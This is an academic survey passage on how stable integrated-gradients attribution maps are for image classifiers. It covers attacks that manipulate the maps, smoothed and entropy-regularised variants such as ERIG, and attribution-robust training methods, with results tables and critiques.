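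Sundararajan and colleagues recommend adding up the scores, comparing the total with $f(x) - f(x')$, and using more steps if the two disagree. The figures for *GNN-VIEW* come from this check. It would catch the error in the ripple example, where the total is too high by 2. But it tests only the total, and errors in different features can cancel. Suppose we add a second ripple, $-0.01\sin(200x_2)$, and set both features to 1.005. With 32 steps the scores are 3.02 and −1.005 when both should be 1.005, yet their total is exactly right. *GNN-VIEW* also compares each map with the one from twice as many steps. That comparison would expose the error in this example, because both scores are correct with 64 steps.

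## Attack and noise tests of integrated gradients on trained models

The bounds on how much an IG map can change assume a smooth network and depend on constants that nobody can compute for a deep one. Researchers have therefore tested real networks by perturbing images and measuring how the maps change. One perturbation that rearranges the map without changing the prediction proves that the map is fragile at that input, but failing to find one doesn't prove the map robust, because a better search might succeed. Random noise is an even weaker test. Only a proof can rule out every attack, and such certificates exist for some smoothed attributions.

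An attack on a ReLU network's gradient map can fail even when the map is fragile. To change a map efficiently, an attacker needs to know how it responds to each pixel, which depends on the network's second derivatives. In a ReLU network, these are zero except at the kinks, so a search that relies on them has no direction to move in and the plain gradient looks perfectly robust. To avoid this, Ghorbani et al. and Dombrowski et al. replace ReLU with softplus during the search, then test the resulting image on the original network.

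### Searching for the worst perturbation

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked two CNNs in their 2017 paper, published at the AAAI conference in 2019. The first was SqueezeNet, a compact network pretrained on ImageNet, which they tested on 512 photographs it classified correctly. They trained the second on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and it reached 73% accuracy. For each image they computed the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and IG with 100 steps. DeepLIFT and IG used an average image as the baseline instead of a black one. They scaled every map to sum to one, so an attack couldn't succeed merely by shrinking the scores.

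The attacker looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_\delta \; D\big(R(x),\, R(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and the same predicted class,}$$

where $R$ is the map, $D$ measures how much two maps differ, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change on the 0–255 scale. Ghorbani and colleagues used two versions of $D$. The top-k attack lowers the combined score of the $k$ pixels that ranked highest at the start. The centre attack works with the map's centre of mass, the average pixel position weighted by score, and moves it as far as possible.

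Both attacks take 300 steps. Each step moves every pixel value by 0.5 in the direction that raises $D$, then cuts any change larger than $\epsilon$ back to $\epsilon$. At the end, the attacker picks the image whose map changed most among those that kept their label. As a control, Ghorbani and colleagues shifted each pixel up or down by $\epsilon$ at random.

IG was the most robust of the three methods to both random shifts and attacks. It ranked first on top-1,000 intersection, rank correlation and how far the centre of mass moved. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar. The paper plots IG's lead as curves but doesn't give a number for it.

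IG was still unstable despite its lead. With random shifts of 8, it too lost more than 70% of its top 1,000 pixels. A photograph of this size has about 50,000 pixels, so two unrelated maps would share about 2% of their top 1,000. The maps under random noise were therefore still related to the originals, as their unchanged overall shape also suggests. The two attacks did far more damage than random shifts for all three methods, and even an $\epsilon$ of 2 changed the maps significantly.

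Averaging may not be the only reason IG did better than the plain gradient. IG multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which a small perturbation hardly changes. Pixels far from the baseline therefore tend to keep high scores even when the gradients change. However, DeepLIFT's scores also depend on this distance, and IG did better than DeepLIFT too. Testing gradient times input would have separated the two effects, but Ghorbani and colleagues didn't include it.

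The CIFAR-10 maps were steadier than the ImageNet maps, which Ghorbani and colleagues take as support for their argument that high dimension makes attributions fragile. But the networks differed too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension. The top-k measure also favoured CIFAR-10 because it counted the top 100 of 1,024 pixels, so two unrelated maps would overlap by about 10%, compared with 2% for ImageNet.

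In some of Ghorbani and colleagues' examples, the network became more confident in its label while the attribution map became unrecognisable. To see why attacks needn't change the prediction, they took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared the direction that changes the gradient map fastest with the direction that changes the score fastest. The two were generally close to perpendicular. Two random directions in 3,072 dimensions would also be close to perpendicular, so the result shows only that the two directions are unrelated.

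Their analysis of a two-layer network gives a reason. If the hidden units' weights are mutually perpendicular, the map changes fastest along the weights of the unit with the strongest curvature, while the score changes fastest along a mixture of all the units' weights. With 100 units that contribute equally, the angle between these two directions is 84°.

### Steering the map towards a chosen picture

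Dombrowski and colleagues built an attack that makes an attribution map resemble one the attacker has chosen. This is more dangerous than only scrambling the map, which might leave the user with a picture that looks wrong. In their opening example, the attacked photograph's map shows a line of text saying that the explanation was manipulated.

The attack starts from the original image $x$ and uses gradient descent to lower

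$$\mathcal{L} = \big\|h(x_{\text{adv}}) - h^t\big\|^2 + \gamma\,\big\|g(x_{\text{adv}}) - g(x)\big\|^2,$$

where $h$ is the attribution map, $h^t$ the target map, $g$ the network's output and $\gamma$ a weight. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second holds the output still.

Dombrowski and colleagues ran 100 attacks on VGG-16, a CNN trained on ImageNet, for each of six attribution methods: the plain gradient, gradient times input, IG and three methods that modify the backward pass. IG used a black baseline and 30 steps. In each attack, they took the target map from one randomly chosen photograph and perturbed another to match it, so that a photograph of a dog, for instance, ended up with the map of a cat.

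The attack worked on all six methods. The attacked maps closely resembled their targets by three similarity measures, the photographs looked almost unchanged, and every label stayed the same. The class probabilities typically changed by about 0.001 in total.

The IG result confirms on a real network that completeness, which fixes only the sum of the scores, does little to keep an attribution map stable.

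The attack doesn't show whether IG is harder to manipulate than the other methods. The attack's formula doesn't limit the size of the perturbation, and the researchers tuned the step size and number of steps separately for each method. Their evidence on IG comes from a single network, because they report their successful attacks on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121 only for the plain gradient.

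### An attack without access to the network's insides

Both of these attacks require the network's weights, which an outsider often doesn't have. Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *EXIAA*, describe an attack that needs only the model's predictions and attribution maps. It works in four steps:

1. Classify the original image and note the class with the second-highest probability.
2. Among other images of that class, find one that the model classifies with high confidence.
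3. Compute the attribution map of this second image and select a share $k$ of the values with positive scores, starting from the highest.
4. At those positions, move the original image a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the second image.

If the original shows a dog and the runner-up class is "cat", the attack adds a faint trace of the features most distinctive of a cat. With $\alpha = 0.03$, no value on the 0–255 scale can change by more than 8. The attack takes one pass and uses no optimisation.

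Pesce and colleagues tested it on photographs from 500 ImageNet classes with two networks, the CNN ResNet-18 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They measured the sum of the absolute changes in all scores as a percentage of the sum of the original scores. As a control they added Gaussian noise. These are the average changes for $\alpha = 0.03$ and $k = 20\%$:

| Method | ResNet-18, attack | ResNet-18, noise | ViT-B/16, attack | ViT-B/16, noise |
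|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 56.4% | 45.7% | 57.7% | 30.3% |
| IG | 52.1% | 45.6% | 49.1% | 17.8% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP | 49.0% | 41.9% | 88.6% | 41.1% |

DeepLIFT SHAP averages DeepLIFT maps over several baselines. Two unrelated maps with normally distributed scores of equal spread would differ by about 141%, so these attacks alter the maps considerably but don't make them unrelated to the originals. When the attack used IG maps, the probability of the predicted class changed by an average of 1.4 percentage points on ResNet-18 and 1.5 on the transformer.

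IG does slightly better than the plain gradient in every column. On ResNet-18, noise damages IG nearly as much as the attack does. It does more damage than the attack at every $\alpha$ that Pesce and colleagues tried when the attack changes only 1% of the positively scored values. With $\alpha = 0.03$, for example, noise changed the IG maps by 17.5% and the attack by 14.0%. Their general claim that the attack outperforms noise therefore fails for IG on this network at the least visible settings.

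On the transformer, the attack changed the IG maps almost three times as much as noise did. A noise test alone would have made IG look quite stable. But part of this gap may come from the size of the perturbation, because the noisy images resembled the originals more closely than the attacked ones did.

### Other ways to average

Several other methods take gradients at different points from IG or turn them into credit in a different way.

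Dombrowski and colleagues found that SmoothGrad, which averages maps over noisy copies of the input, could largely undo their attack. As they increased the noise, the map of an attacked image came to resemble the original map again.

An attacker who knows that SmoothGrad is in use can attack the averaged map directly. When Dombrowski and colleagues did this with 10 noisy copies of the input per map, the resulting maps were further from the attacker's target than without smoothing. Softplus smoothing of the network gave similar protection with less computation and made all six attribution methods, including IG, harder to manipulate. The attacks on SmoothGrad covered only the plain gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the methods that modify the backward pass.

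Myana and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to IG on six networks, averaging the maps from 10 noisy copies of each input. Max-sensitivity fell on all six. Relative input stability (RIS), which corrects for the size of the scores, improved on the three transformers but worsened on EfficientNet, MobileNetV4 and ResNet101, where it rose from 30 to 141. To keep computation constant, they cut the steps per path from 200 to 20, and the coarser sums may account for some of the worsening.

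The other methods are easiest to compare in a form that Myana and colleagues use. Divide the path into points $x^{(0)}, \dots, x^{(K)}$. Each step changes the output by $\delta f^{(k)} = f(x^{(k)}) - f(x^{(k-1)})$, and the method shares that change among the features:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_i^{(k)}\,\delta f^{(k)}, \qquad \sum_i w_i^{(k)} = 1.$$

- **IG** makes the share $w_i$ proportional to the gradient $g_i$ times the distance the feature moves.
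- **Blur IG** keeps IG's rule but changes the path, which runs from a blurred copy of the image to the sharp one.
- **Guided IG** also changes the path. It picks its points one after another so as to avoid regions where the gradient is large.
- **IDGI** (Important Direction Gradient Integration) keeps the straight path but makes the share proportional to $g_i^2$.
- **Entropy-Regularized IG** (ERIG), which Myana and colleagues introduced in 2026, also uses $g_i^2$ but passes it through a softmax.

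The table shows how the methods performed on ResNet101. Each stability score is the worst result from 50 random perturbations. Insertion reveals the pixels in order of their scores and measures how quickly the model's confidence rises, so higher is better. Deletion removes them in the same order, so lower is better.

| Method | Max-sensitivity | RIS | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.687 | 30.3 | 0.395 | 0.388 |
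| SmoothGrad | 0.139 | 102.3 | 0.183 | 0.514 |
| Blur IG | 0.175 | 12.5 | 0.310 | 0.430 |
| Guided IG | 0.372 | 88.4 | 0.381 | 0.577 |
| IDGI | 0.010 | 18.7 | 0.492 | 0.321 |
| ERIG | 0.000086 | 1.07 | 0.489 | 0.327 |

Guided IG was designed to produce cleaner heatmaps, but its RIS is almost three times IG's. A likely reason is that the algorithm makes discrete choices about which pixels to move next, and a tiny perturbation can change one of these choices and therefore the path.

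Blur IG had a lower RIS than IG on all six networks and ranked second to ERIG. IDGI had the second-best max-sensitivity on all six.

### Entropy-regularised weights

ERIG's weights at each point of the path are

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(g_j^2/\tau)}.$$

Myana and colleagues derive this formula by maximising the entropy of the weights, which is highest when all weights are equal, while still requiring enough weight on sensitive features. A low temperature $\tau$ concentrates the credit on the few features with the largest gradients, and a high $\tau$ spreads it evenly. They tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and settled on $\tau = 3$.

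Suppose one step raises the output by 0.2 and the three features have gradients 1, −0.9 and 0.1 and move equal distances. The methods divide the 0.2 as follows:

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.000 | −0.900 | 0.100 |
| IDGI | 0.110 | 0.089 | 0.001 |
| ERIG, $\tau = 3$ | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.054 |

Each row adds up to 0.2. IG's scores are much larger, but they have opposite signs and mostly cancel. Squaring removes the signs, so IDGI and ERIG give the second feature a positive score even though it pulled the output down. ERIG also gives the third feature, which hardly matters, more than a quarter of the total.

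The softmax also makes ERIG's shares depend on the scale of the gradients. If all three gradients were ten times smaller, IDGI's shares would stay the same, but ERIG's would become 0.3338, 0.3336 and 0.3327. The effect of a given temperature therefore depends on the gradients' units. Storing pixels from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1 divides every gradient by 255 and every squared gradient by about 65,000.

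The theoretical case for ERIG is a bound on how far its map moves when the input moves by $\eta$:

$$\|\Delta\mathrm{ERIG}\| \;\le\; \Big(L_f + \tfrac12 L_g|\Gamma|\Big)\|\eta\| \;+\; \frac{L_f^2\,L_g\,|\Gamma|}{2\tau}\,\|\eta\| \;+\; \text{terms of order } \|\eta\|^2.$$

$L_f$ limits how fast the output can change, $L_g$ limits how fast the gradient can change, and $|\Gamma|$ is the length of the path. The first term covers changes in the amounts $\delta f$ to be shared out, and the second covers changes in the shares. Only the second term depends on the temperature $\tau$, and it halves when $\tau$ doubles.

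The proof requires smooth gradients, which ResNet101 lacks because it uses ReLUs. Myana and colleagues extend the proof to a slightly blurred version of such a network. Less blurring keeps this version closer to the real network but raises the limit on $L_g$. The bound also can't explain why max-sensitivity was so low, because its first term would be the same for a map that assigned all the attribution to one pixel.

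### How much of ERIG's lead comes from scale

On ResNet101, ERIG's max-sensitivity is about 8,000 times lower than IG's, but its RIS is only 28 times lower. Max-sensitivity depends on the size of the scores and RIS doesn't, so dividing 8,000 by 28 suggests that IG's scores are about 280 times larger than ERIG's. This estimate is rough because each figure summarises 100 images.

ERIG's scores are small because its weights are never negative and, at $\tau = 3$, seem to be nearly equal. If the 150,528 scores of an image add up to 1, the length of the map is at least

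$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.0026,$$

and only a completely uniform map is that short. Suppose a uniform map explains an output that random noise changes by 0.033. The map's length then changes by $0.033 \times 0.0026 = 0.000086$, which is ERIG's max-sensitivity. A map that says nothing about which pixels matter could therefore get the same score.

Myana and colleagues provide evidence that ERIG's maps are nearly uniform. They estimate the random variation between neighbouring pixels on ResNet101 at about $4 \times 10^{-9}$. If the scores sum to about 1, the average pixel scores about $2 \times 10^{-5}$, thousands of times more. The visible pattern would then be a slight variation on a nearly uniform background, which the software makes visible by stretching the colour scale. However, they also found that ERIG's weights were as concentrated as IDGI's where the output changes fastest,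 which is hard to reconcile with nearly uniform maps.

RIS doesn't fully solve the problem, because a flat background increases the map's norm without changing its pattern. In the earlier example, a 1% change in the input turned the map (10, 8, 3, 2, 1) into (10, 3, 8, 2, 1), with an RIS of 53. Adding 100 to every score gives (110, 108, 103, 102, 101) and (110, 103, 108, 102, 101). The same two features still swap places and the rescaled heatmaps look the same, but the RIS drops to 3.0, an 18-fold improvement. Some of ERIG's 28-fold lead could have the same cause.

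A variant of ERIG supports this suspicion. Myana and colleagues kept the weights but gave each one the sign of its gradient, so that the background no longer had the same sign everywhere. RIS on ResNet101 rose from 1.07 to 41.6, above IG's 30.3. It also rose on the other five networks but stayed below IG's. Myana and colleagues attribute the loss of stability to signs that flip when a gradient passes through zero.

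ERIG also lost its lead in RIS in one experiment, which used a vision transformer fine-tuned to recognise cat and dog breeds. Its RIS was 26.0, the worst of the six methods, while IG's was 10.2. ERIG still had the best max-sensitivity.

The fidelity results show that ERIG's pattern contains information. Across six networks and three measures, it beat the best rival by an average of 0.44%, which is effectively a tie. On ResNet101 it was slightly behind IDGI on insertion and deletion, and behind IG on the third measure, which tracks accuracy as pixels are restored to a blurred image. All three measures use only the order of the attribution scores, so a flat background does not lower ERIG's results.

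The near-tie with IDGI is what the formula predicts. When $g_i^2$ is much smaller than $\tau$,

$$w_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\left(1 + \frac{g_i^2 - \overline{g^2}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of features and $\overline{g^2}$ the average squared gradient. The order of the pixels then depends on their squared gradients, as it does for IDGI.

ERIG also located objects better. On ResNet101, the overlap between its highlighted regions and the object's outline after rescaling was 0.162, compared with 0.129 for SmoothGrad and 0.078 for IG. Scale can't explain this advantage, but the overlap doesn't measure how stable the maps are.

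### Testing ERIG with adversarially chosen directions

In an appendix, Myana and colleagues attack IG, IDGI and ERIG with the gradient-ascent search that roughly tripled IG's max-sensitivity on ResNet101. Each search takes 100 steps and must leave the predicted class unchanged. They leave out Guided IG, because its discrete choices rule out this kind of search, and Blur IG, because they judged that attacking it would take too much computation.

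| Network | IG, random | IG, search | IDGI, random | IDGI, search | ERIG, random | ERIG, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 30.3 | 117.3 | 18.7 | 65.5 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| EfficientNet | 18.8 | 65.0 | 12.7 | 77.8 | 1.27 | 14.2 |
| MobileNetV4 | 23.1 | 40.6 | 16.0 | 39.7 | 2.20 | 11.1 |
| ViT-Base | 20.6 | 52.3 | 15.9 | 58.3 | 4.95 | 4.35 |
| EVA-02 | 134.2 | 65.5 | 13.4 | 65.7 | 1.60 | 4.07 |
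| DeiT3 | 42.1 | 77.7 | 13.1 | 62.0 | 0.76 | 1.90 |

The figures are RIS values. ERIG has the lowest in every row, but the size of its advantage doesn't always carry over from the random test to the search, although Myana and colleagues conclude that it does. On EfficientNet, the search raised ERIG's RIS elevenfold and IG's three-and-a-half-fold, which cut ERIG's lead over IG from a factor of 15 to less than 5. The random test badly underestimated how far ERIG's maps can move on that network.

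The search did no better than random noise for ERIG on ResNet101 and ViT-Base, and for IG on EVA-02. The search results are medians over images, so a different way of averaging may explain some of these reversals. The search also maximises the angle between maps rather than RIS, so it may have missed worse perturbations. The low values for ERIG on ResNet101 and ViT-Base are therefore weak evidence of robustness.

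The flat background also affects this test. A search could reorder many of ERIG's top pixels while barely changing RIS, because the pattern contributes so little to the map's norm. Top-k intersection or rank correlation would reveal this, but Myana and colleagues do not report either measure for the random perturbations or the search.

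## Retraining experiments that penalise changes in attributions

Averaging gradients along a path doesn't protect IG maps from an attacker, so researchers have also tried changing the network. Attribution-regularised training adds a loss term that penalises changes in attributions near each training example. *Robust Attribution Regularization* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of the first such penalties. Because the method also perturbs the training images, as adversarial training does, a fair test compares it with adversarial training alone rather than with an ordinary network.

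### Two objectives and a two-step loop

Chen and colleagues apply IG to the loss $\ell$ instead of the class score, and they use the original image $x$ as the baseline instead of a black one. The path runs from $x$ to a perturbed copy $x'$, and the scores $\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')$ divide the change in the loss among the pixels. Their first objective, IG-NORM, adds up the absolute values of these scores:

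$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta)+\lambda\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\big\|_1\Big].$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The second objective, IG-SUM-NORM, also replaces the loss on the original image with the loss on the perturbed one:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big\{\ell(x',y;\theta)+\beta\big\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\big\|_1\Big\}\Big].$$

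Training repeats two steps:

1. **Attack step:** hold the weights fixed and search for the $x'$ that makes the inner term as large as possible.
2. **Gradient step:** hold $x'$ fixed and adjust the weights to lower the objective.

Both steps differentiate IG, which already contains derivatives, so they need second derivatives. They are also slow. On MNIST the attack step makes 40 moves per image, and each move needs gradients at 10 points on the path. The gradient step then uses 50 points.

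### How adversarial training already limits attributions

Suppose the penalty used the ordinary sum of the scores instead of the sum of their absolute values, with $\lambda = 1$. By completeness the scores add up to $\ell(x')-\ell(x)$, so the objective for each example becomes

$$\ell(x)+\max_{x'}\big[\ell(x')-\ell(x)\big]=\max_{x'}\ell(x').$$

This is adversarial training, which therefore already controls attributions to some extent. This control is weak because positive and negative scores can cancel. If one pixel contributes +5 to the change in the loss and another −5, the sum is zero, but the absolute values add up to 10.

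In a one-layer network nothing cancels, and the two goals coincide. Such a network computes a weighted sum $w\cdot x$. With labels $y$ of 1 or −1, its loss is $g(-y\,w\cdot x)$, where $g$ is convex and never falls as its argument rises, as in logistic regression. The worst perturbation moves every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Every score is then positive or zero, so the two sums are equal. With $\lambda=1$, both IG-NORM and adversarial training reduce to

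$$g\big(-y\,w\cdot x+\epsilon\|w\|_1\big).$$

The same reasoning applies approximately to a deep network if the loss is nearly linear within the allowed perturbations. IG-NORM and adversarial training then differ only to the extent that the loss is nonlinear over those perturbations.

### The penalty is not the change in the heatmap

The heatmap that a user sees is usually computed along a path from a black image, while the penalty covers only the short path from $x$ to $x'$. The penalty can therefore be small even when the heatmap changes a lot. For $\max(x_1,x_2)$, IG with a zero baseline moves all the attribution from the first feature to the second when the input changes from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01), a total change of 2.02. The attributions along the short path are (−0.005, 0.005), so the penalty is only 0.01. The function $f=x_1$ has the same worst-case penalty when each feature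 can move by 0.01, even though its attribution always stays on the first feature.

The penalty limits the size of the loss gradients around $x$, since $\|\mathrm{IG}^{\ell}(x,x')\|_1$ cannot exceed $\epsilon$ times the average sum of the gradients' absolute values. Chen and colleagues show that approximating the integral with a single point turns the penalty into an older one on gradient size. Small gradients near $x$ may make the heatmap more stable, but the penalty doesn't cover most of the path from the black baseline to $x$.

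### Results, and how much adversarial training delivers alone

Chen and colleagues trained small CNNs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing), and residual networks on German traffic signs and Flower (17 kinds of flower). They attacked the IG maps with the top-k attack by Ghorbani and colleagues. The perturbation limit was 8 on the 0–255 scale for the traffic signs and flowers. It was 10% of the range from black to white for Fashion-MNIST and 30% for MNIST, where a perturbation that large is easy to see.

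The last column of the table divides the gain from adversarial training by the total gain of IG-SUM-NORM, both measured from ordinary training.

| Dataset and measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | IG-SUM-NORM | Share due to adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, top-100 | 46.6% | 62.6% | 72.5% | 62% |
| Fashion-MNIST, top-100 | 39.0% | 46.1% | 72.1% | 21% |
| Traffic signs, top-100 | 54.2% | 68.9% | 74.0% | 74% |
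| Flower, top-1000 | 8.1% | 55.9% | 66.3% | 82% |
| MNIST, Kendall | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 49% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Kendall | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 77% |
| Traffic signs, Kendall | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 82% |
| Flower, Kendall | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 94% |

Adversarial training accounts for more than half of the gain in six of the eight rows. The penalty contributes most on Fashion-MNIST, where it adds 26 points to top-100 intersection but little to the rank correlation. Chen and colleagues write that their models consistently have more robust attributions than adversarially trained ones. In this table, that is true of IG-SUM-NORM but not of IG-NORM, whose rank correlation is slightly below that of adversarial training on Fashion-MNIST and Flower.

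Most of the loss in accuracy also comes from adversarial training. On MNIST, accuracy falls from 99.2% with ordinary training to 98.4% with adversarial training and 98.3% with IG-SUM-NORM. On Fashion-MNIST the figures are 90.9%, 85.7% and 85.4%. The traffic signs are an exception, with figures of 98.6%, 97.6% and 95.7%, so the penalty lowers accuracy more than adversarial training does. On Flower the figures are 86.8%, 83.8% and 82.4%, but the test set has only 136 images. The three networks classified 118, 114 and 112 of them correctly, and the two-image difference between the last two is too small to show much about the penalty.

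The benefit partly carries over to the plain gradient, which the penalty doesn't use directly. On Flower, top-1000 intersection for plain gradient maps was 6.7% with ordinary training, 54.1% with adversarial training and 65.6% with IG-SUM-NORM. On Fashion-MNIST, however, IG-SUM-NORM did slightly worse than adversarial training (54.9% against 58.4%), so the large gain for IG on that dataset is specific to IG.

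### Trouble with the optimisation

Chen and colleagues report that training did not minimise the penalty effectively. When IG-NORM training on MNIST ended, the ordinary loss was about 1, but the penalty was still between 10 and 20. The problem was worse in deeper networks because gradient descent followed very unstable trajectories. The researchers suspect that the cause is numerical instability in the second derivatives of deep networks, but they say the architectures themselves may also be unsuited to stable attributions. A large weight on the penalty kept training from converging, while a small one didn't stabilise the attribution maps.

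The results vary with the number of points used to approximate the integral in the gradient step, which suggests that they are noisy. More points give a more accurate approximation, so the results should stabilise as the number grows. On MNIST, an IG-NORM network had a top-100 intersection of 71.4% with 50 points, 63.6% with 60 and 59.7% with 100, and the last figure is below that of adversarial training. Chen and colleagues used 50 because it gave the best attribution robustness. Changing this minor setting moved the result by about 12 percentage points, which is more than IG-SUM-NORM's 10-percentage-point lead over adversarial training on the same dataset.

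The starting weights also affect attribution stability. Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2020), in *FAR*, trained MNIST networks from seven kinds of random initialisation and attacked their plain gradient maps. Adversarially trained networks were all about 99% accurate, but their top-k intersection ranged from 11% to 40%. For networks trained with a penalty on attribution change, it ranged from 30% to 39%. The penalty made the outcome more predictable, but adversarial training did better with one of the seven initialisations, so a comparison based on one training run per method can easily favour the wrong method.

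### Training the gradient to resemble the image

Singh, Kumari and colleagues (2019), in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, avoid comparing two maps during training. They reason that if the gradient at every input looks like that input, two similar images must have similar gradients. With $g(x)$ for the gradient of the correct class's score, the triangle inequality gives

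$$\max_\delta\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\le 2\max_\delta\|g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\|+\epsilon.$$

The training loss uses directions instead of these distances. Let $d(g,x)=1-\cos(g,x)$, which is zero when the gradient and the image point the same way. The penalty is

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big[d(g^{y},x)-d(g^{r},x)\big]\Big),$$

where $g^{y}$ is the gradient for the correct class and $g^{r}$ the one for the highest-scoring wrong class. It falls when the first gradient aligns with the image and the second turns away from it. The attack step takes only three moves and needs no integral.

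On CIFAR-10, top-k intersection of the IG maps under attack was 40.3% with ordinary training, 69.0% with adversarial training and 92.9% with gradient alignment. Accuracy was 95.3%, 87.3% and 89.8% respectively, so alignment beat adversarial training on both measures. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, top-k intersection was 60.4% with ordinary training. Alignment raised it by only one point, and adversarial training lowered it to 39.7%.

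On Flower, alignment scored 79.8%, no better than the 80.8% that adversarial training scored on the same network. The comparison table by Singh and colleagues lists IG-SUM-NORM at only 66.3%, but that score comes from the much narrower network that Chen and colleagues trained, so the difference in network size explains alignment's whole lead over IG-SUM-NORM.

Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020), in *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, tested their own method on both sizes of network, which allows a fairer comparison:

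| Training on Flower | Accuracy, small network | Top-k, small network | Accuracy, wide network | Top-k, wide network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 8.1% | 93.9% | 38.2% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 55.9% | 92.6% | 80.8% |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 82.4% | 66.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Singh and colleagues | not tested | not tested | 93.2% | 79.8% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | 83.1% | 69.5% | 90.3% | 95.5% |

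Replacing the small network with the wide one raised the adversarially trained result by 25 points, more than any penalty added.

Alignment also depends on how bright the relevant pixels are. Sarkar and colleagues point out that it pulls attributions away from a dark object and towards bright pixels elsewhere. Ivankay and colleagues found a related weakness on MNIST, where most pixels are black. A zero-valued pixel contributes nothing to the match between gradient and image, so training has no target for it. Top-k intersection on MNIST was 52% with alignment, the same as with adversarial training.

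### Weighting the change by importance

Sarkar and colleagues use two penalties. One concerns the shape of the map. It pushes the correct class's attribution onto a few pixels and spreads the attribution of the runner-up class evenly over the image. The other depends on each pixel's IG score $A_i$ and its change $\Delta_i$ under the perturbation:

$$\sum_{i\in P_1}|\Delta_i|+\sum_{i\in P_2}|A_i\,\Delta_i|.$$

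$P_1$ contains the pixels whose scores move towards or past zero, and $P_2$ contains those whose scores move further from it. If an important pixel's score falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the penalty is 0.1, but if it rises to 0.6, the penalty is only 0.05. The penalty is even smaller when an unimportant pixel becomes important. A rise from 0.01 to 0.51 adds only 0.005, even if the pixel now outranks every other. An attacker needs this kind of rise to highlight a different region.

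Sarkar and colleagues compute $\Delta_i$ using IG along the path from the original image to the perturbed one, and treat it as equal to the difference between the two images' attribution maps computed from a black baseline. Completeness makes the totals equal, but the individual scores can differ, as they did for the maximum function.

The method still scored well on the small networks, with a top-k intersection of 81.0% on MNIST, 81.5% on Fashion-MNIST and 77.2% on the traffic signs, 3 to 9 points above IG-SUM-NORM. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, either penalty alone gave roughly half to three quarters of that improvement. Training took up to 25% longer than with the method of Chen and colleagues. Sarkar and colleagues present these figures as medians over the test images, while Chen and colleagues describe theirs as averages, so the comparison is uncertain.

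Sarkar and colleagues also asked ten people which of three maps was truest to the object in the picture. On Flower, 70% chose the map from the new method, 30% chose the one from Chen and colleagues' method, and none chose the one from adversarial training. This shows that the maps look convincing, but it doesn't show whether they reflect what the network uses.

### Penalising the change in the IG map directly

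Ivankay and colleagues put earlier penalties into one general form, in which any smooth measure of dissimilarity can compare the maps at $x$ and $x'$. Their own version computes both IG maps from black and penalises a low Pearson correlation $r$ between them:

$$\min_\theta\sum_x\Big\{\ell(x,y)+\lambda\max_{x'}\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-r\big[\mathrm{IG}(x'),\mathrm{IG}(x)\big]\big)\Big\}.$$

This penalty does register the flip in the maximum function. They call this objective AAT, and AdvAAT when it also uses the loss on the perturbed image. These are the results on Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, averaged over three runs:

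| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under prediction attack | Top-300 | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 8% | 0.20 |
| Adversarial | 80.0% | 68.2% | 81% | 0.78 |
| Gradient alignment | 82.3% | 67.7% | 92% | 0.86 |
| AAT | 88.4% | 0.02% | 91% | 0.78 |
| AdvAAT | 80.2% | 61.1% | 90% | 0.79 |

The AAT results show that attributions can be stable even when predictions are not robust. An attacker can change nearly all of AAT's labels, yet its maps are at least as stable as those of the adversarially trained network, and its accuracy is almost the same as with ordinary training. The test may somewhat overstate how stable AAT's maps are, because the attack on the map stops once the label changes, and AAT's labels change easily. But the ordinary network has equally fragile labels and scored only 8%, so early stopping cannot explain the whole result.

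The loss of accuracy was larger on CIFAR-10. AAT reached a top-100 intersection of 86%, but its accuracy was 73.7%, compared with 89.9% for ordinary training and 80.3% for adversarial training.

### Distance or direction

Wang and Kong (2022), in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall's Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, argue that penalties on distance target the wrong quantity. They show three perturbed maps that are equally far from the original but have very different rank correlations with it. They therefore penalise the angle between the maps:

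$$\mathcal{L}(x',y;\theta)+\lambda\big(1-\cos[\mathrm{IG}(x),\mathrm{IG}(x')]\big).$$

The first term is an adversarial training loss. The cosine term is meant to stabilise how the class score is divided among the pixels, which completeness does not determine.

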